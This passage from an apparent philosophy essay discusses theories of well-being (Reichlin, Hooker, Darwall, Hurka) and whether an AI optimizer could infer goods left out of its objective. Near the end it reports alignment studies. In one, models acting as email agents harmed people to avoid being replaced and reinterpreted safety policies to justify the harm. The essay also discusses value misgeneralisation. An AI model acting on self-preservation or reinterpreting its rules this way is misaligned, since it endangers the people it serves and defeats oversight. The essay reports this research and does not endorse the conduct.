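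However, the test also admits things that aren't basic goods. Running water meets all five conditions, though it is only a means to health and comfort. Nearly everyone wants it, people who grew up with a distant well are glad to get it and stay glad, and those who have always had it rarely think about it until they lose it. Reichlin could require that people want the thing for its own sake, but then he has to distinguish what people miss in itself from what they miss because of its effects. Illness is also miserable partly because of its effects, so the experience of losing one's health can't by itself show that health is a basic good.

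The conditions may also exclude too much. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because it generally doesn't provide durable satisfaction. Yet your five minutes in the sun seemed good for you, even if the satisfaction ended when you left the bench. And a good that few people have encountered can't meet the first condition, however much people would enjoy it. Reichlin leaves his list open, but he couldn't add such a good until most people had come to want it.

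The conditions don't explain why friendship is good, either. Reichlin says that people's actual desires reveal a thing's value but don't constitute it. He has to say this, since otherwise knowledge would stop being good for anyone if most people lost interest in it. But then widespread desire is only evidence that friendship is good, and something else makes it good.

Reichlin explains desirability by appeal to human nature. Friendship is desirable because human beings are social animals, and knowledge is desirable because they are intelligent ones. He thinks this is compatible with perfectionism but doesn't require a metaphysical theory of the human essence. On his account, friendship is good for Ana because it is desirable, and it is desirable because she is a social being. Prinzing says that friendship is good for Ana simply because she is social, and it is hard to see what he loses by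 leaving out desirability.

Reichlin's conditions could still help with the selection problem. If oppressing people brings no lasting satisfaction, the conditions give a reason to count our capacity for affection but not our capacity for domination. This reason doesn't presuppose that domination is bad for the person who dominates. But it depends on whether oppressors actually lack lasting satisfaction, and some seem to have stayed satisfied for decades.

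### Fit as a part of well-being

In *Fittingness and well-being*, Hooker (2024) asks whether having attitudes that fit their objects is itself part of a person's well-being. He assumes an objective list and looks for fittingness within its items. He explicitly takes no position on whether fittingness explains goodness.

Hooker finds it in several of them. Knowledge requires true belief, and true beliefs are fitting. An autonomous person can't be deluded about the facts relevant to her choices. A deep friendship requires each friend to have many true beliefs about the other, and Hooker thinks the affection should arguably be fitting too. On this view, if Ana's friend were a thoroughly bad man who didn't merit her affection, their friendship would do her no good in itself. Hooker also mentions a milder view, on which it would do her some good, but less than a friendship with someone who merited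 her affection.

This gives merit a role in explaining how much a particular friendship benefits Ana, but not the role it has in the fitting-attitude formula. Here her friend merits affection, whereas in the formula the friendship merits being wanted for Ana's sake. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Hooker resists giving fit a larger role. Rossi and Tappolet, in *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness*, hold that well-being consists in happiness whose emotions, moods and pleasures fit their objects. Hooker replies with the case of Amir, who lived three centuries ago on the other side of the world from his sister. Her letters led him to believe that she had a happy family and many friends, but she was lonely and worn out by dull work. He died without learning the truth. Hooker thinks that Amir's joy made his life better even though it didn't fit hers, and this is surely right.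 Amir could still have missed something by being wrong about her.

Bruno-Niño (2023), in *Fit and Well-Being*, defends the more modest claim that we get an extra benefit when our reactions fit their objects. In an example of hers that Hooker discusses, Cocoa finishes a beautiful drawing. She might feel joyful pride, or be glad that the drawing exists but feel nothing about having made it, or merely have a pleasant sensation. Bruno-Niño thinks that Cocoa benefits most from pride because only pride really fits what she has done. Hooker finds the argument powerful but suggests that joyful pride may simply be a sweeter or richer experience than the others.

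If Bruno-Niño is right, a list theorist may have to add fit to her list or revise some of its items. She would find this out by comparing lives, as Hooker and Fletcher do for other candidate goods. If she added fit, we could ask why it is good for people, just as we ask about friendship.

### Whether merit explains anything

Ewing and Scanlon would agree that friendship merits desire because of what friendship is. But this adds little to the list theorist's explanation of why friendship is good for people. If we ask her why Ana's friendship is good for Ana, she can say that it merits being wanted for Ana's sake. If we ask why it merits this, she will mention the affection and trust between the two friends, which she could have mentioned in answer to the first question. If her list has six items, she has replaced six unexplained facts about what is good for people with six unexplained facts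 about what merits desire. Scanlon himself doubted that all good things share a good-making property, and his analysis gives him no reason to change his mind.

The goods now have a feature in common, since all of them merit desire. But the building inspector's two houses also have a feature in common, since both are illegal, though for different reasons. Suppose someone tells her that for a house to be illegal is for the council to be entitled to have it pulled down. This is informative, and it explains why the owners should worry. It doesn't explain why the law forbids tall houses, or help her find out whether it also forbids thatched roofs.

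Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that Ewing's definition didn't explain even that much. According to a friend's record of a 1949 conversation, he compared it to making a ball out of three lumps of soft mud, because "good", "right" and "admire" are all vague. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that it is informative to learn how three vague notions fit together. That seems a fair defence of the definition. But Bradley wanted to know why certain things are on the list, and you can fully understand how goodness relates to desire without knowing that.

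Merit might explain more if an attitude's fittingness depends on the attitude as well as on its object, as Orsi and Garcia (2021) argue in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*. A great painting merits admiration and not anger partly because of what admiration is. By the same reasoning, friendship would merit desire partly because of what it is to want something for someone's sake. Since this attitude is the same for every item on the list, its nature could be part of a common explanation.

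Orsi and Garcia use the point against fitting-attitude accounts. If goodness were the same property as meriting a favourable attitude, whatever explained the merit would also explain the goodness. But to explain why pain is bad, we only have to say what pain is like. A theory of aversion seems irrelevant to that explanation, even if we need one to explain why aversion is the fitting response. Their main target is plain goodness, and they mention that a defender might retreat to narrower notions, such as being admirable or being good for someone. They find this unattractive because it gives up the general analysis, but a theorist of well-being may not need a general analysis.

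She would still need to say what standard is built into wanting something for a person's sake. If the standard is that the thing be good for that person, the account restates what it was meant to explain. If the standard is more definite, such as bringing lasting satisfaction or exercising the person's capacities, it determines which items are on the list. Someone who accepts that standard could propose it directly, without mentioning merit, as hedonists and perfectionists do.

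## Goodness as what one should want for someone one cares about

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) tries to avoid the circularity that threatens the fitting-attitude formula by starting from what it is to care for a person. On his rational care account, what is good for someone is what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her.

### From caring to what is good for her

The account has four steps.

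1. Caring for someone comes first. A man who cares for Ana wants her life to go well, but it is Ana he cares about, and he wants these things for her sake.
2. In caring for her, he treats her as worth caring for.
3. Insofar as he cares for her, he ought to let her good guide what he wants and does.
4. For something to be good for Ana just is for it to be something one should want for her, for her sake. "Should" has a broad sense here, meaning that the desire is rational or makes sense.

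The first step is to distinguish caring about a person from merely wanting her to do well. Darwall thinks someone could come to want another's good by association, as John Stuart Mill thought people come to want money even when it buys them nothing. For example, a hospital manager who has earned a bonus for every recovery for twenty years might come to want patients to recover even without one. If a patient died, he would be disappointed, as he would be if any other wish of his were frustrated, but someone who cared about the patient would be sad on her behalf.

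Darwall explains the third step by comparing care with having an aim. If you aim to catch a train and have to leave by six to do it, you must either leave by six or give up the aim. It doesn't follow that you have any reason to catch the train. Similarly, a man's caring for Ana doesn't alone give him reasons to promote her good. If it did, the reasons would disappear when he stopped caring. They depend instead on whether she is worth caring for, and in caring for her he accepts that she is.

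Many philosophers would accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. We ought to believe what is true, but being true isn't the same as being what we ought to believe, and well-being might be related to care in the same way. Darwall replies with the case of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him could agree on all the facts of this sort and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. But if they agree that the book has sold 12 copies, they can't disagree about whether it is true that it has. Darwall concludes that being good for someone is itself a normative matter, and that the two people must be disagreeing about whether to want, for the novelist's sake, that he have this belief.

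The case seems to show that "good for" is normative, but it less clearly shows what the two people disagree about. They could say that they disagree about whether the belief benefits the novelist, and that once they settle this, they will know what to want for him.

### What she wants and what is simply good

On Darwall's account, what is good for a person can differ from what they want, and even from what they would rationally want. Darwall describes a man with depression who would rather stay in bed, though he knows that he would enjoy an evening with friends and benefit from it. The man agrees that going out would be better for him but asks why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. He is wrong about his worth but isn't contradicting himself, so the meaning of "good for him" can't include the claim that he has a reason to pursue it. A friend who sympathises with him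 sees that he matters, even while he can't.

The difference also shows up when people make sacrifices. If a person's good were whatever she valued, she could sacrifice her own good only through weakness of will. But people often give up some of their own good for something they value more. Darwall mentions that some of what he tries to provide for his children may benefit them only decades after his death, when it can hardly benefit him.

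The account also separates what is good for someone from what is good overall, or "simply good". Someone who cares for a cruel man won't, for the man's own sake, want him to suffer, even if it is simply good that he gets what he deserves. However, Darwall thinks that a benefit to Ana will seem to someone who cares about her not only good for her but also good absolutely, or "agent-neutrally", meaning good from everyone's standpoint and not just Ana's or that person's.

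### The claim about valuable activities

Darwall also thinks that the best life for a person is one of activities in which she appreciates things that have worth, such as beauty or the value of other living beings. In one of his examples, someone listens with full enjoyment to Samuel Barber's *Knoxville: Summer of 1915*. Her experience benefits her, but she is attending to the beauty of the music, which anyone could in principle appreciate. In another, parents find that raising their children is among the most satisfying things they have done, partly because it has made them appreciate each child's worth.

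For Darwall, both the experience and the worth matter. Someone might love a worthless thing, or do something of great worth and find it empty. Darwall allows that either life may have some good in it, but he thinks that experience and worth together contribute far more. Like the combined theory that Parfit sketched, this view still needs a list, in this case of the things that have worth.

The claim about activities doesn't follow from the analysis of "good for". Suppose Ana's mother cares deeply about her but is a hedonist, who thinks pleasant experience is the only thing worth wanting for Ana's sake. She can accept all four steps above and still deny that appreciating worthwhile things is good in itself. She may be wrong, but she hasn't misunderstood what "good for" means. Darwall's argument from the novelist requires that people who care about someone can coherently disagree about what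 is worth wanting for that person's sake.

People can also accept the claim about activities without accepting the analysis. *Darwall on Rational Care* (Raz 2006) places Darwall's view of the good life in a family that descends from Aristotle and includes Scanlon's view and Raz's own. Scanlon explains goodness in terms of reasons and doesn't need to mention care.

*Deconstructing Welfare* (Wolf 2006) describes the two parts of Darwall's theory as logically independent, though Darwall suggests that they lend each other some support. He argues that caring for someone involves an agent-neutral standpoint, so we shouldn't be surprised if what we ought to want for her from that standpoint depends on agent-neutral values. But this seems to confuse the value of a benefit with what the benefit consists in. A dog's pleasure in lying in the sun may be good from everyone's standpoint, although the dog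 isn't appreciating anything of worth. The same could be true of everything that benefits Ana.

### A parent's choice

Ruth has to decide where to live with her nine-year-old son, Sam, and she must choose between security, learning and friendship. If they stay where they are, she keeps a secure job and the house, and Sam's grandparents live nearby. If they move to the city, Sam can go to a school that would teach him the mathematics he loves, but the rent would use up her savings. If they move back to their old village, he will be with his two closest friends again, but the school is poor and she might struggle to find work.

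The rational care account excludes some of Ruth's reasons. She might like the idea of having a clever son, hate the drive to the village, or wish there were more mathematicians in the world. These could be good reasons for her to choose one place over another, but they have nothing to do with what is good for Sam.

The account also affects how Ruth should treat Sam's own wishes. Darwall discusses a toddler who refuses to eat his broccoli. The refusal may have no weight of its own, but it is evidence that making him eat it would upset him. Once a child has become a competent adult, his parents have to give his wishes independent weight. They do so because they owe him respect as well as care, and respect means treating him as someone with the standing to run his own life. His wishes still don't determine what is good for him. At nine, Sam is somewhere in between. If he begs to go back to the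 village, this is evidence that he is lonely, and perhaps his wish should also have a little weight of its own in his mother's decision. At twenty he could choose the village for himself, and Ruth would have no right to stop him even if she thought he was making a mistake.

The account has helped Ruth to ask the right question, but she still has to answer it. She needs ordinary facts, such as whether Sam makes friends easily and whether the city school is as good as people claim. Even if she knows all this, she has to decide whether understanding mathematics is good for Sam in itself, or only because it will help him to get work he enjoys. She also has to decide whether two years with his best friends are worth more to him than two years of good teaching, and how much risk to take with the family's savings.

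Sam's father might care about him just as much and come to a different conclusion. According to the rational care account, they disagree about what one should want for Sam, and at least one of them may be mistaken. But the account doesn't imply which of them is mistaken, and caring more won't help them find out.

The claim about valuable activities helps Ruth a little more. Sam would appreciate something of worth in doing mathematics and in being with his friends, whereas a paid-off house looks more like a means to other things. This may be a reason to count security for less, provided that he will be safe enough in any of the three places. But the claim doesn't rank learning and friendship against each other, and a parent who thinks that feeling safe is part of a good childhood, not just a condition of one, will disagree that security should count for less.

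### Whether care already involves the idea of well-being

Hurka (2020) objects in a footnote to *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’* that the analysis seems circular, since to care for someone arguably just is to want what is in some sense good for her. He credits the point to Connie Rosati and Fletcher. If they are right, "what one should want for Ana insofar as one cares for her" means "what one should want for Ana insofar as one wants what is good for her", which does not explain what it is for something to be good for her.

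Darwall agrees that he can't define care in terms of well-being, but replies that he doesn't need to define it at all. He thinks care is a natural psychological kind, something that exists in human minds whether or not we can say what it is. People could talk about sleep, and usually tell who was asleep, long before anyone could define it. He cites psychological research on empathy and sympathy as evidence that people have a distinct mechanism of this kind, which he calls sympathetic concern. He also points out that we often explain why someone wants good things for Ana by saying that he cares about her, but never the reverse. If caring about her were just wanting good things for her, it would be hard to see why the explanation works in only one direction.

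A critic can answer that care may be impossible to separate from well-being even if we can refer to care without defining it. Suppose someone tells us that he cares deeply about Ana but has no inclination to want her to be well, safe, or spared any harm. We would think that he didn't know what "care" meant, rather than that he cared about her in an unusual way.

This isn't quite decisive. A three-year-old may pat a crying baby and want the crying to stop, and she seems to care about the baby although she probably has no concept of how well a life goes. Caring about someone may involve wanting many particular things for her, such as relief from pain, and we may form the general idea of her good later. In that case, anyone who cares about Ana would want things that are good for her, but he could want them without thinking of them as good for her.

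A harder problem is deciding what counts as care. Consider a man who is devoted to his wife, misses her when she is away and weeps when she is ill, but keeps her from seeing her friends. Many of us would say that he doesn't really care about her, or that his care is badly mixed up with something else, probably because he is making her life worse. Even if psychologists counted his whole attitude as sympathetic concern, we would hardly let it determine what is good for his wife. But if we use our views about her well-being to decide which parts of his attitude are care, we can't use care to explain what her well-being is. Perfectionists face much the same difficulty in the selection problem.

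### Wanting things for someone that don't benefit her

Fred Feldman titled his 2006 comment on Darwall's book *What Is the Rational Care Theory of Welfare?* The question is fair because "insofar as one cares for her" has more than one reading. On one reading, a thing is good for Ana if anyone who cares for her should want it. But Ana's brother cares for her, and he should want a distant famine to end, as everyone should. The end of the famine would then be good for Ana even if it made no difference to her life.

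Darwall responded to his critics in *Reply to Feldman, Hurka, and Rosati* (2006). The book's wording already favours a narrower reading, on which a thing is good for Ana only if one should want it *for her*, for her sake. Her brother should want the famine to end for the sake of the people who are starving, not for Ana's.

This deals with the famine but not with every case. Suppose Sam, now nineteen, knocks down a cyclist and drives away. Nobody saw him. Ruth wants him to go to the police, although she expects him to lose his job and perhaps go to prison. She wants this partly for the cyclist's sake but also, she would say, for Sam's. If she is right to want it for his sake, the rational care account implies that confessing is good for him. Yet it seems possible that he should confess even though his life will go worse if he does.

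The first of two good replies is that Ruth may think the confession will benefit him after all. She may expect that hiding what he did will damage his friendships, or she may agree with Fletcher that virtue is a basic good. In that case she disagrees with Hooker about what is good for people, and her case is not a counterexample to the analysis.

But Ruth could agree with Hooker that acting rightly isn't part of well-being, and could expect Sam to forget the whole thing within a month. One can reply to this version of the case with Darwall's distinction between care and respect. He notes that by doing something "for a person's sake" we sometimes mean doing it out of respect. Ruth may want Sam to confess because she regards him as a responsible adult who should answer for what he does. She would then be valuing him for himself, but not in the way that determines what is good for him.

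The reply seems right about Ruth, but it makes the account depend even more on our being able to identify care without using the idea of well-being. Ruth loves her son, and her wish that he confess may feel much the same to her as her wish that he be happy. The obvious way to tell which wish comes from care is to ask which of the two things would benefit him.

Darwall suggests that if we can sensibly care about a canyon for its own sake, then the canyon has a welfare, and things can be good or bad for it. He presents this as a possible consequence for environmental ethics. Someone who doubts that anything benefits a canyon could argue that we can care about things that have no well-being, so care and well-being aren't as closely connected as his analysis requires.

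In another response to critics, *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf* (2006), Darwall put questions about the concept of welfare and questions about care under separate headings but called them interconnected. Ruth's case shows why it is difficult to answer one set without the other.

### Whether "good for" is a distinct idea

Hurka's main argument is that the account has nothing to analyse, contrary to what all of these objections assume. He accepts that "good for" has many legitimate uses. Saying that a tax cut was good for the rich may just describe it as giving them money. Calling a thing good for you may mean that it is simply good and is part of your life. But Hurka denies that there is a further evaluative idea distinct from being simply good.

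Hurka compares two views on which we ought to promote only pleasure. Both start from the premise that we ought to promote what is simply good. The first adds that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. The second adds just that only pleasure is simply good. Since both reach the same conclusion, Hurka asks what the phrase "good for individuals" adds.

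It might add that a good must stand in some relation to the person, for example by suiting her nature. But simple goodness can depend on such relations too. Knowledge involves a relation between someone's beliefs and the world, and many philosophers have thought it simply good. If the difference doesn't lie in such a relation, the value itself must somehow be a value "for" her, which Hurka finds unintelligible. He adds that anyone choosing between benefits to two different people needs to judge which outcome is better, and not just better for one of them.

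The rational care account seems to answer the question of what "for" adds, since it explains the word in terms of caring about a particular person. Hurka discusses an example of Kraut's that tests this, in which a mathematician teaches her son mathematics only because it is good that mathematical knowledge exist. Kraut finds her motive chilly. Hurka agrees that something is wrong with her but thinks he can explain it without "good for". On his view, her son's enjoyment is simply good, and she is ignoring it in favour of something with less value or none.

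Suppose she starts to promote her son's enjoyment because enjoyment is simply good and he is a convenient person to produce it in. She now pursues the right thing but, like the hospital manager, still doesn't seem to want it for her son's sake. Hurka could reply that this is a fault in her attitude to her son and doesn't show that his enjoyment has a second kind of value. He could also say that her son is himself simply good and that his enjoyment has value partly because of this.

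Hurka's position has more trouble with the cruel man who deserves to suffer. If his suffering is simply good and is a state of him, it seems to follow that it is good for him. Hurka suggests blocking this with a further condition, such as that anything good for a person must be good because it pleases her or fulfils one of her desires. But someone who thinks that knowledge is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it can't accept that condition. Hurka also distinguishes goods that improve a person's life from goods that improve only some larger whole, such as the state of the world. This handles the case better, since the man's suffering might improve the world without improving his life. However, "what improves someone's life" is very close to what most philosophers mean by "good for".

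If Hurka is right, the rational care account has no distinct value to analyse. List theorists lose much less, because they can ask which states of a person are simply good and make her life better. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are still the obvious candidates, and Bradley's questions about them still apply.

### Whether care explains the list

Darwall's analysis concerns what we mean when we call something good for someone. He distinguishes it from theories that answer what are roughly the enumerative and explanatory questions, and he doesn't himself offer it as an answer to Bradley.

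We can see the difference by asking Ruth why she should want Sam to have friends. She would naturally answer that friendship is good for him. On the rational care account, this answer only repeats that one should want friendship for him. As with merit, a real explanation would have to come from what friendship itself is like. Similarly, telling an appointments committee to choose the candidate whom a fair-minded person would choose is sound advice that rules out favouritism, but the members still need to know what the job requires.

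So rational care gives a standard that everything on the list must meet, but it doesn't explain why friendship meets it or why a saucer of mud doesn't. Unlike a bare list, it does explain why Sam's good should matter to other people, namely that Sam himself matters.

The standard can also make Fletcher's test of virtue clearer. People comparing a kind life with an equally happy cruel one could ask which they would want for their own child, for the child's sake, to avoid judging which person is better. Most parents would probably choose the kind life, but Ruth's wish that Sam confess is a reason to be careful about what that choice shows.

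## Whether an explanation lets an optimizer infer omitted goods

The optimizer in the opening example gave up 50 units of knowledge for one extra unit of pleasure because its objective contained only friendship and pleasure. Its designers might have avoided this by giving it an explanation of why those two are good for people, but only if it could infer from the explanation that knowledge is good for them too.

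### Finding a principle and applying it

An agent that starts from a list would have to reason in two steps.

1. From the goods on the list, it infers the principle that explains why they are good for people.
2. From that principle and facts about people, it infers that something else is good for them.

Chemists have reasoned successfully in much this way. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern he had found among the known elements to predict the properties of some unknown ones, and gallium, discovered four years later, fitted one of his predictions. Chemists could test the pattern by looking for the elements it predicted, but we can check an agent's prediction that something is good for people only by judging lives with and without it. We would therefore still need the kind of judgement that Fletcher relies on.

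The agent can find a principle only if its list is mostly correct and there is a principle behind it, and Scanlon doubted that there is one. *Complexity of value*, an article from the online forum LessWrong, claims that one page of computer code could not encode a long list of goods by the philosopher William Frankena, partly because simple definitions probably can't separate the valuable forms of the items from the worthless ones. This could be true even if there is a short principle, such as "It is good for people to exercise their central capacities". Most of the complexity might lie in the facts about those capacities, which an agent could learn by studying people.

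To apply the principle, the optimizer must be able to tell whether something falls under it without already knowing whether that thing is good. It also needs facts about human beings, where a powerful AI system might do much better than any philosopher. Finally, it needs to know how much the new good matters. If it worked out that knowledge is good but counted 50 units of it as worth half a unit of pleasure, it would make the same trade as before.

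Designers who knew the right principle could give it to the agent, which would then only have to apply it. As Fletcher says, if we could establish an explanatory theory, we could do without a list. But nobody has established one yet.

### A test with three goods withheld

We can use a thought experiment to compare which omitted goods each of the main approaches would recover. The agent's list contains knowledge, achievement and friendship, but leaves out aesthetic enjoyment, simple pleasure and privacy. No one has run this test on a real system, and some of the results are open to argument.

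Looking at a sunset can stand for aesthetic enjoyment, and five minutes in the sun for simple pleasure. Privacy needs more explanation, because it usually benefits people as a means to something else, such as feeling at ease. Suppose Dina and Eve live alone and their lives are identical except that Eve's neighbour has hidden a camera in her kitchen. Nobody ever finds out, and he never uses what he sees. If Dina's life goes better than Eve's, privacy seems to be good in itself. But one could instead say that the neighbour wrongs Eve without making her worse off. None of the lists discussed so far includes privacy, so it comes closer than aesthetic enjoyment or simple pleasure to being a good that nobody has proposed.

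| Approach | Aesthetic enjoyment | Simple pleasure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurka's perfectionism | In part. Following the structure of a fugue takes well-organised beliefs, but enjoying a sunset need not. | No. Sitting in the sun involves no far-reaching beliefs or aims. | No. Eve carries out the same plans as Dina and only has one more false belief. |
| Kraut's account | Yes. Looking with enjoyment exercises the senses and emotions. | In part. Enjoying warmth uses the senses, but the account doesn't explain why a greater pleasure is better. | Unclear. It depends on whether controlling what others see is one of our social powers. |
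| Rational care | Only if the agent can already judge that beauty is worth appreciating. | Only if the agent can already judge that pleasure is worth wanting for someone. | Unclear. We may want Eve to be free of the camera out of respect for her, not care. |
| Self-evidence | Yes, but by a separate insight. Finnis recognised it in 1980 and later counted it as a kind of knowledge. | No. Finnis and his colleagues treat enjoyment as part of other goods. | Probably not. They could analyse it as a mixture of practical reasonableness and harmony with others. |
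| Fletcher's tests | Probably, once someone proposes it, unless achievement or knowledge accounts for its value. | Yes, once someone proposes it. The person who enjoys the sun seems slightly better off. | Unclear even then, because people will disagree about Dina and Eve. |

Kraut's account does best, but it has an advantage in this comparison because Kraut developed it from a much wider range of beliefs about what is good than the agent has. An agent that started from knowledge, achievement and friendship could explain all three by our powers to think, to act and to live with other people. Its explanation would not need to mention the senses, and without them the agent would have much more trouble inferring that the sunset or the warm bench is good.

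No approach clearly recovers privacy. We can't tell whether this counts against them, since privacy may not be a basic good. Testing a method on goods we already accept can show whether it would have found them, but we would most like to use it on goods we are undecided about.

Fletcher's tests would also be more powerful for a machine than for a philosopher. Without needing a principle, a machine could propose a million candidates, describe a pair of lives for each and predict which life people would think better. But nearly all the candidates would be worthless, and people's judgements are sometimes wrong. If people wrongly saw a difference in one pair out of a thousand, a million worthless candidates would produce about a thousand false goods. Even a principle we didn't trust very far could help by suggesting which candidates deserve a closer look.

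### Several principles for the same list

Knowledge, achievement and friendship fit at least three principles.

- **Matching.** It is good for a person when her mind and the world match in the right way. When she has knowledge, her belief is true. When she achieves something, her aim succeeds. When she has a friend, he returns her affection.
- **Powers.** It is good for a person to enjoy using her human powers.
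- **Informed desire.** It is good for a person to get what she would want for its own sake if she were well informed.

These principles agree about the list but not about the withheld goods. The pleasure of sitting in the sun doesn't match anything, so it isn't good on the matching principle, but it is on the other two if you want it and enjoy using your senses. Eve presumably wouldn't want a camera in her kitchen if she knew about it, so privacy may be a good on the informed-desire principle. On the matching principle, the camera deprives her only of a true belief about who can see her.

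One of these principles can itself have several versions. Prinzing notes that fulfilling one's nature might consist in developing or exercising capacities, or in reaching states that one's nature calls for. Eve uses her capacities as much as Dina does, but if human nature calls for some part of life to go unobserved, only Dina reaches that state.

A longer and more varied list would rule out some principles. If it included simple pleasure, the agent would have to reject the matching principle. A list of things that aren't good would also help. If it included counting blades of grass, the agent would have to reject or amend the informed-desire principle, since Rawls's mathematician wants to count them no matter what he knows. But no list of ordinary length is likely to rule out all but one principle, and the agent can't use simplicity to choose among the three, because each can be stated in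 one sentence.

People who worried about powerful AI have already discussed this problem. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2011) argued that no simple design would ensure that a self-improving system had good effects. He recommended that such a system learn human values in detail and use them as a basis for further reflection. But in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) warned that a machine that learns ethical principles from particular cases might learn the wrong ones because of coincidences in those cases.

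They illustrated this with a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on pictures held back from its training but failed on new ones. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The held-back pictures had the same coincidence, so testing on them couldn't reveal the mistake. The story may be a legend, but neural networks can make this kind of mistake.

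Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. They had first trained one copy on documents explaining the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents explaining them by attachment to America. After both stages, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

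The explanations therefore affected what each copy did in new cases, although the examples were identical. This is some evidence that an explanation can help a system generalize from its examples as intended. However, the researchers wrote the explanations, and the cheese preferences could not have shown which was correct. An agent that has to find the principle behind a list of three goods is more like a model given only the cheese preferences, without an explanation.

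Li and colleagues also compared an explanation with a longer list. They took five rules of behaviour and added either the reasons for the rules or many more detailed subrules, keeping the two additions about the same length. They then tested larger models as email agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Both additions reduced the harm. They also measured how often the models reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. In one model, this rate fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. In another, it fell from 6% to 0% with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

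If this result holds more widely, it favours giving an AI system reasons as well as a list. But the researchers could decide what their five rules were for, whereas nobody can decide why friendship is good for people. An explanation of why it is good could be wrong, and if it is well written, a system might apply the mistake just as consistently.

### How a principle inherits the gaps in a list

Suppose the agent treats knowledge, achievement and friendship as a complete list. The powers principle implies that simple pleasure is also good, which counts against the principle because pleasure isn't on the list. The matching principle doesn't imply this, so the agent prefers it. The agent has then treated the designers' failure to mention pleasure as evidence for a principle on which pleasure isn't good, and it can't recover the missing good by applying that principle.

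The agent could instead treat the list as correct but incomplete. It would then have no reason to reject a principle that adds simple pleasure, or one that adds envy. To exclude envy, the designers would have to tell it that envy isn't good for people. They would then be using their own judgements about value to choose the principle, as in one half of Kitcher's dilemma, and the agent would have no such help with anything they hadn't considered.

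A dispute about AI shows how much depends on what people have already thought of. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that we build more intelligent machines to value what the first machines had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley-faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* answers that even simple neural networks can learn to tell smiley-faces from human faces. He is right about smiley-faces, but a programmer can include them among the counterexamples only because someone has thought of them. A machine that searches widely may find some other object that resembles a happy face in whatever way the network has learned.

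The agent would have a better chance if it had evidence for a principle from outside the list. Kauppinen's claim that unpleasant feelings have a built-in aim is partly about how feelings work, so an agent might reach it by studying pain, even if its list mentioned neither pain nor pleasure. It would still need a reason to think that meeting this aim is good for anyone, since studying envy might show that envy has a built-in aim too.

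Formal principles avoid the problem of fitting the list too closely because they are compatible with any list. Even a hedonist can accept the fitting-attitude formula or the rational care account. To infer from either that aesthetic enjoyment is a good, an agent must already be able to judge that people's enjoyment of beauty is worth wanting for their sake. Similarly, explaining the instruction "bring the heaviest stone" doesn't help someone who can't compare weights.

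A formal principle can still direct an agent's attention. Fletcher mentions that we might use an account of what it is to be good for someone to identify which things benefit us, or at least to narrow the possibilities. An agent that used the rational care account would know not to count a thing as good for Eve merely because it made her more useful to her employer. It could also study what loving parents want for their children, and might learn about simple pleasure very quickly that way. But it would be relying on the parents' judgements, so it would learn nothing from them about a good that none of them had thought of.

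### When the principle is false

A false principle can imply that something worthless is good. The informed-desire principle implies this about counting blades of grass, and the powers principle may imply it about anything that people enjoy and are able to do, including humiliating one another. A philosopher will treat such a case as a counterexample and probably amend the principle, but an optimizer with no independent judgement about the case would treat it as a newly discovered good and might devote enormous resources to it.

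A false principle can also exclude something good. Prinzing recalls the ancient complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for swine, because pigs can feel pleasure too and a good human life is much richer than theirs. The complaint has some force against the view that only pleasure is good. But an agent that turned it into a principle, and counted as good only what pigs can't have, would remove simple pleasure from the list even if the designers had put it there.

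Designers can protect the items on the list by letting the agent use the principle to add goods but not to remove them. The agent would then keep simple pleasure on the list whatever it concluded about pigs. But if the designers listed something worthless by mistake, the agent couldn't use a true principle to remove it. And a worthless addition can do harm even when nothing is removed, because time and materials used for it are no longer available for friendship.

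Another approach relies on what people would value after reflection, without looking for a principle that explains the goods. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend that an AI system promote the values we would have if we knew more and had more of the desires we want to have. They think this could remove contradictions among our preferences and allow for moral progress. They also list difficulties, such as how to work out what those values would be, whose values to start from, and how far different people's values would converge.

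One advantage of extrapolating preferences is that people who knew more might want goods that no list includes. But reflection can also lead people to stop wanting things that are good. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation might simplify our values by revising those that are accidents of evolution and culture. They ask whether a person would still demand regular ice cream if she could choose her own preferences. Eating ice cream is a clear case of simple pleasure. If she stopped wanting it only because the desire had an accidental origin, she would be giving up something good for a bad reason, since almost everything we value has a partly accidental origin.

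### Inferring a good and acting on it

Suppose the designers do find a true principle, and the optimizer correctly infers from it that knowledge is good for people. If its objective is still the sum of friendship and pleasure, it will make the same trade as before. It can now infer that the trade is bad for people, but its objective gives this no weight. Similarly, a con man may understand well what is good for his victims and use that understanding to cheat them.

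Identifying the familiar goods missing from an optimizer's objective may be easier than getting the optimizer to protect them. A language model can already list beauty, sunshine and privacy among the things people value, because people have written about them at length. An optimizer built on such a model could list many goods that its designers left out of its objective and still sacrifice all of them.

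Experiments have shown that a model can describe one standard and act on another. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which sets out who qualifies and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a language model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples that didn't show which method the clerk was using, because both gave the same answer.

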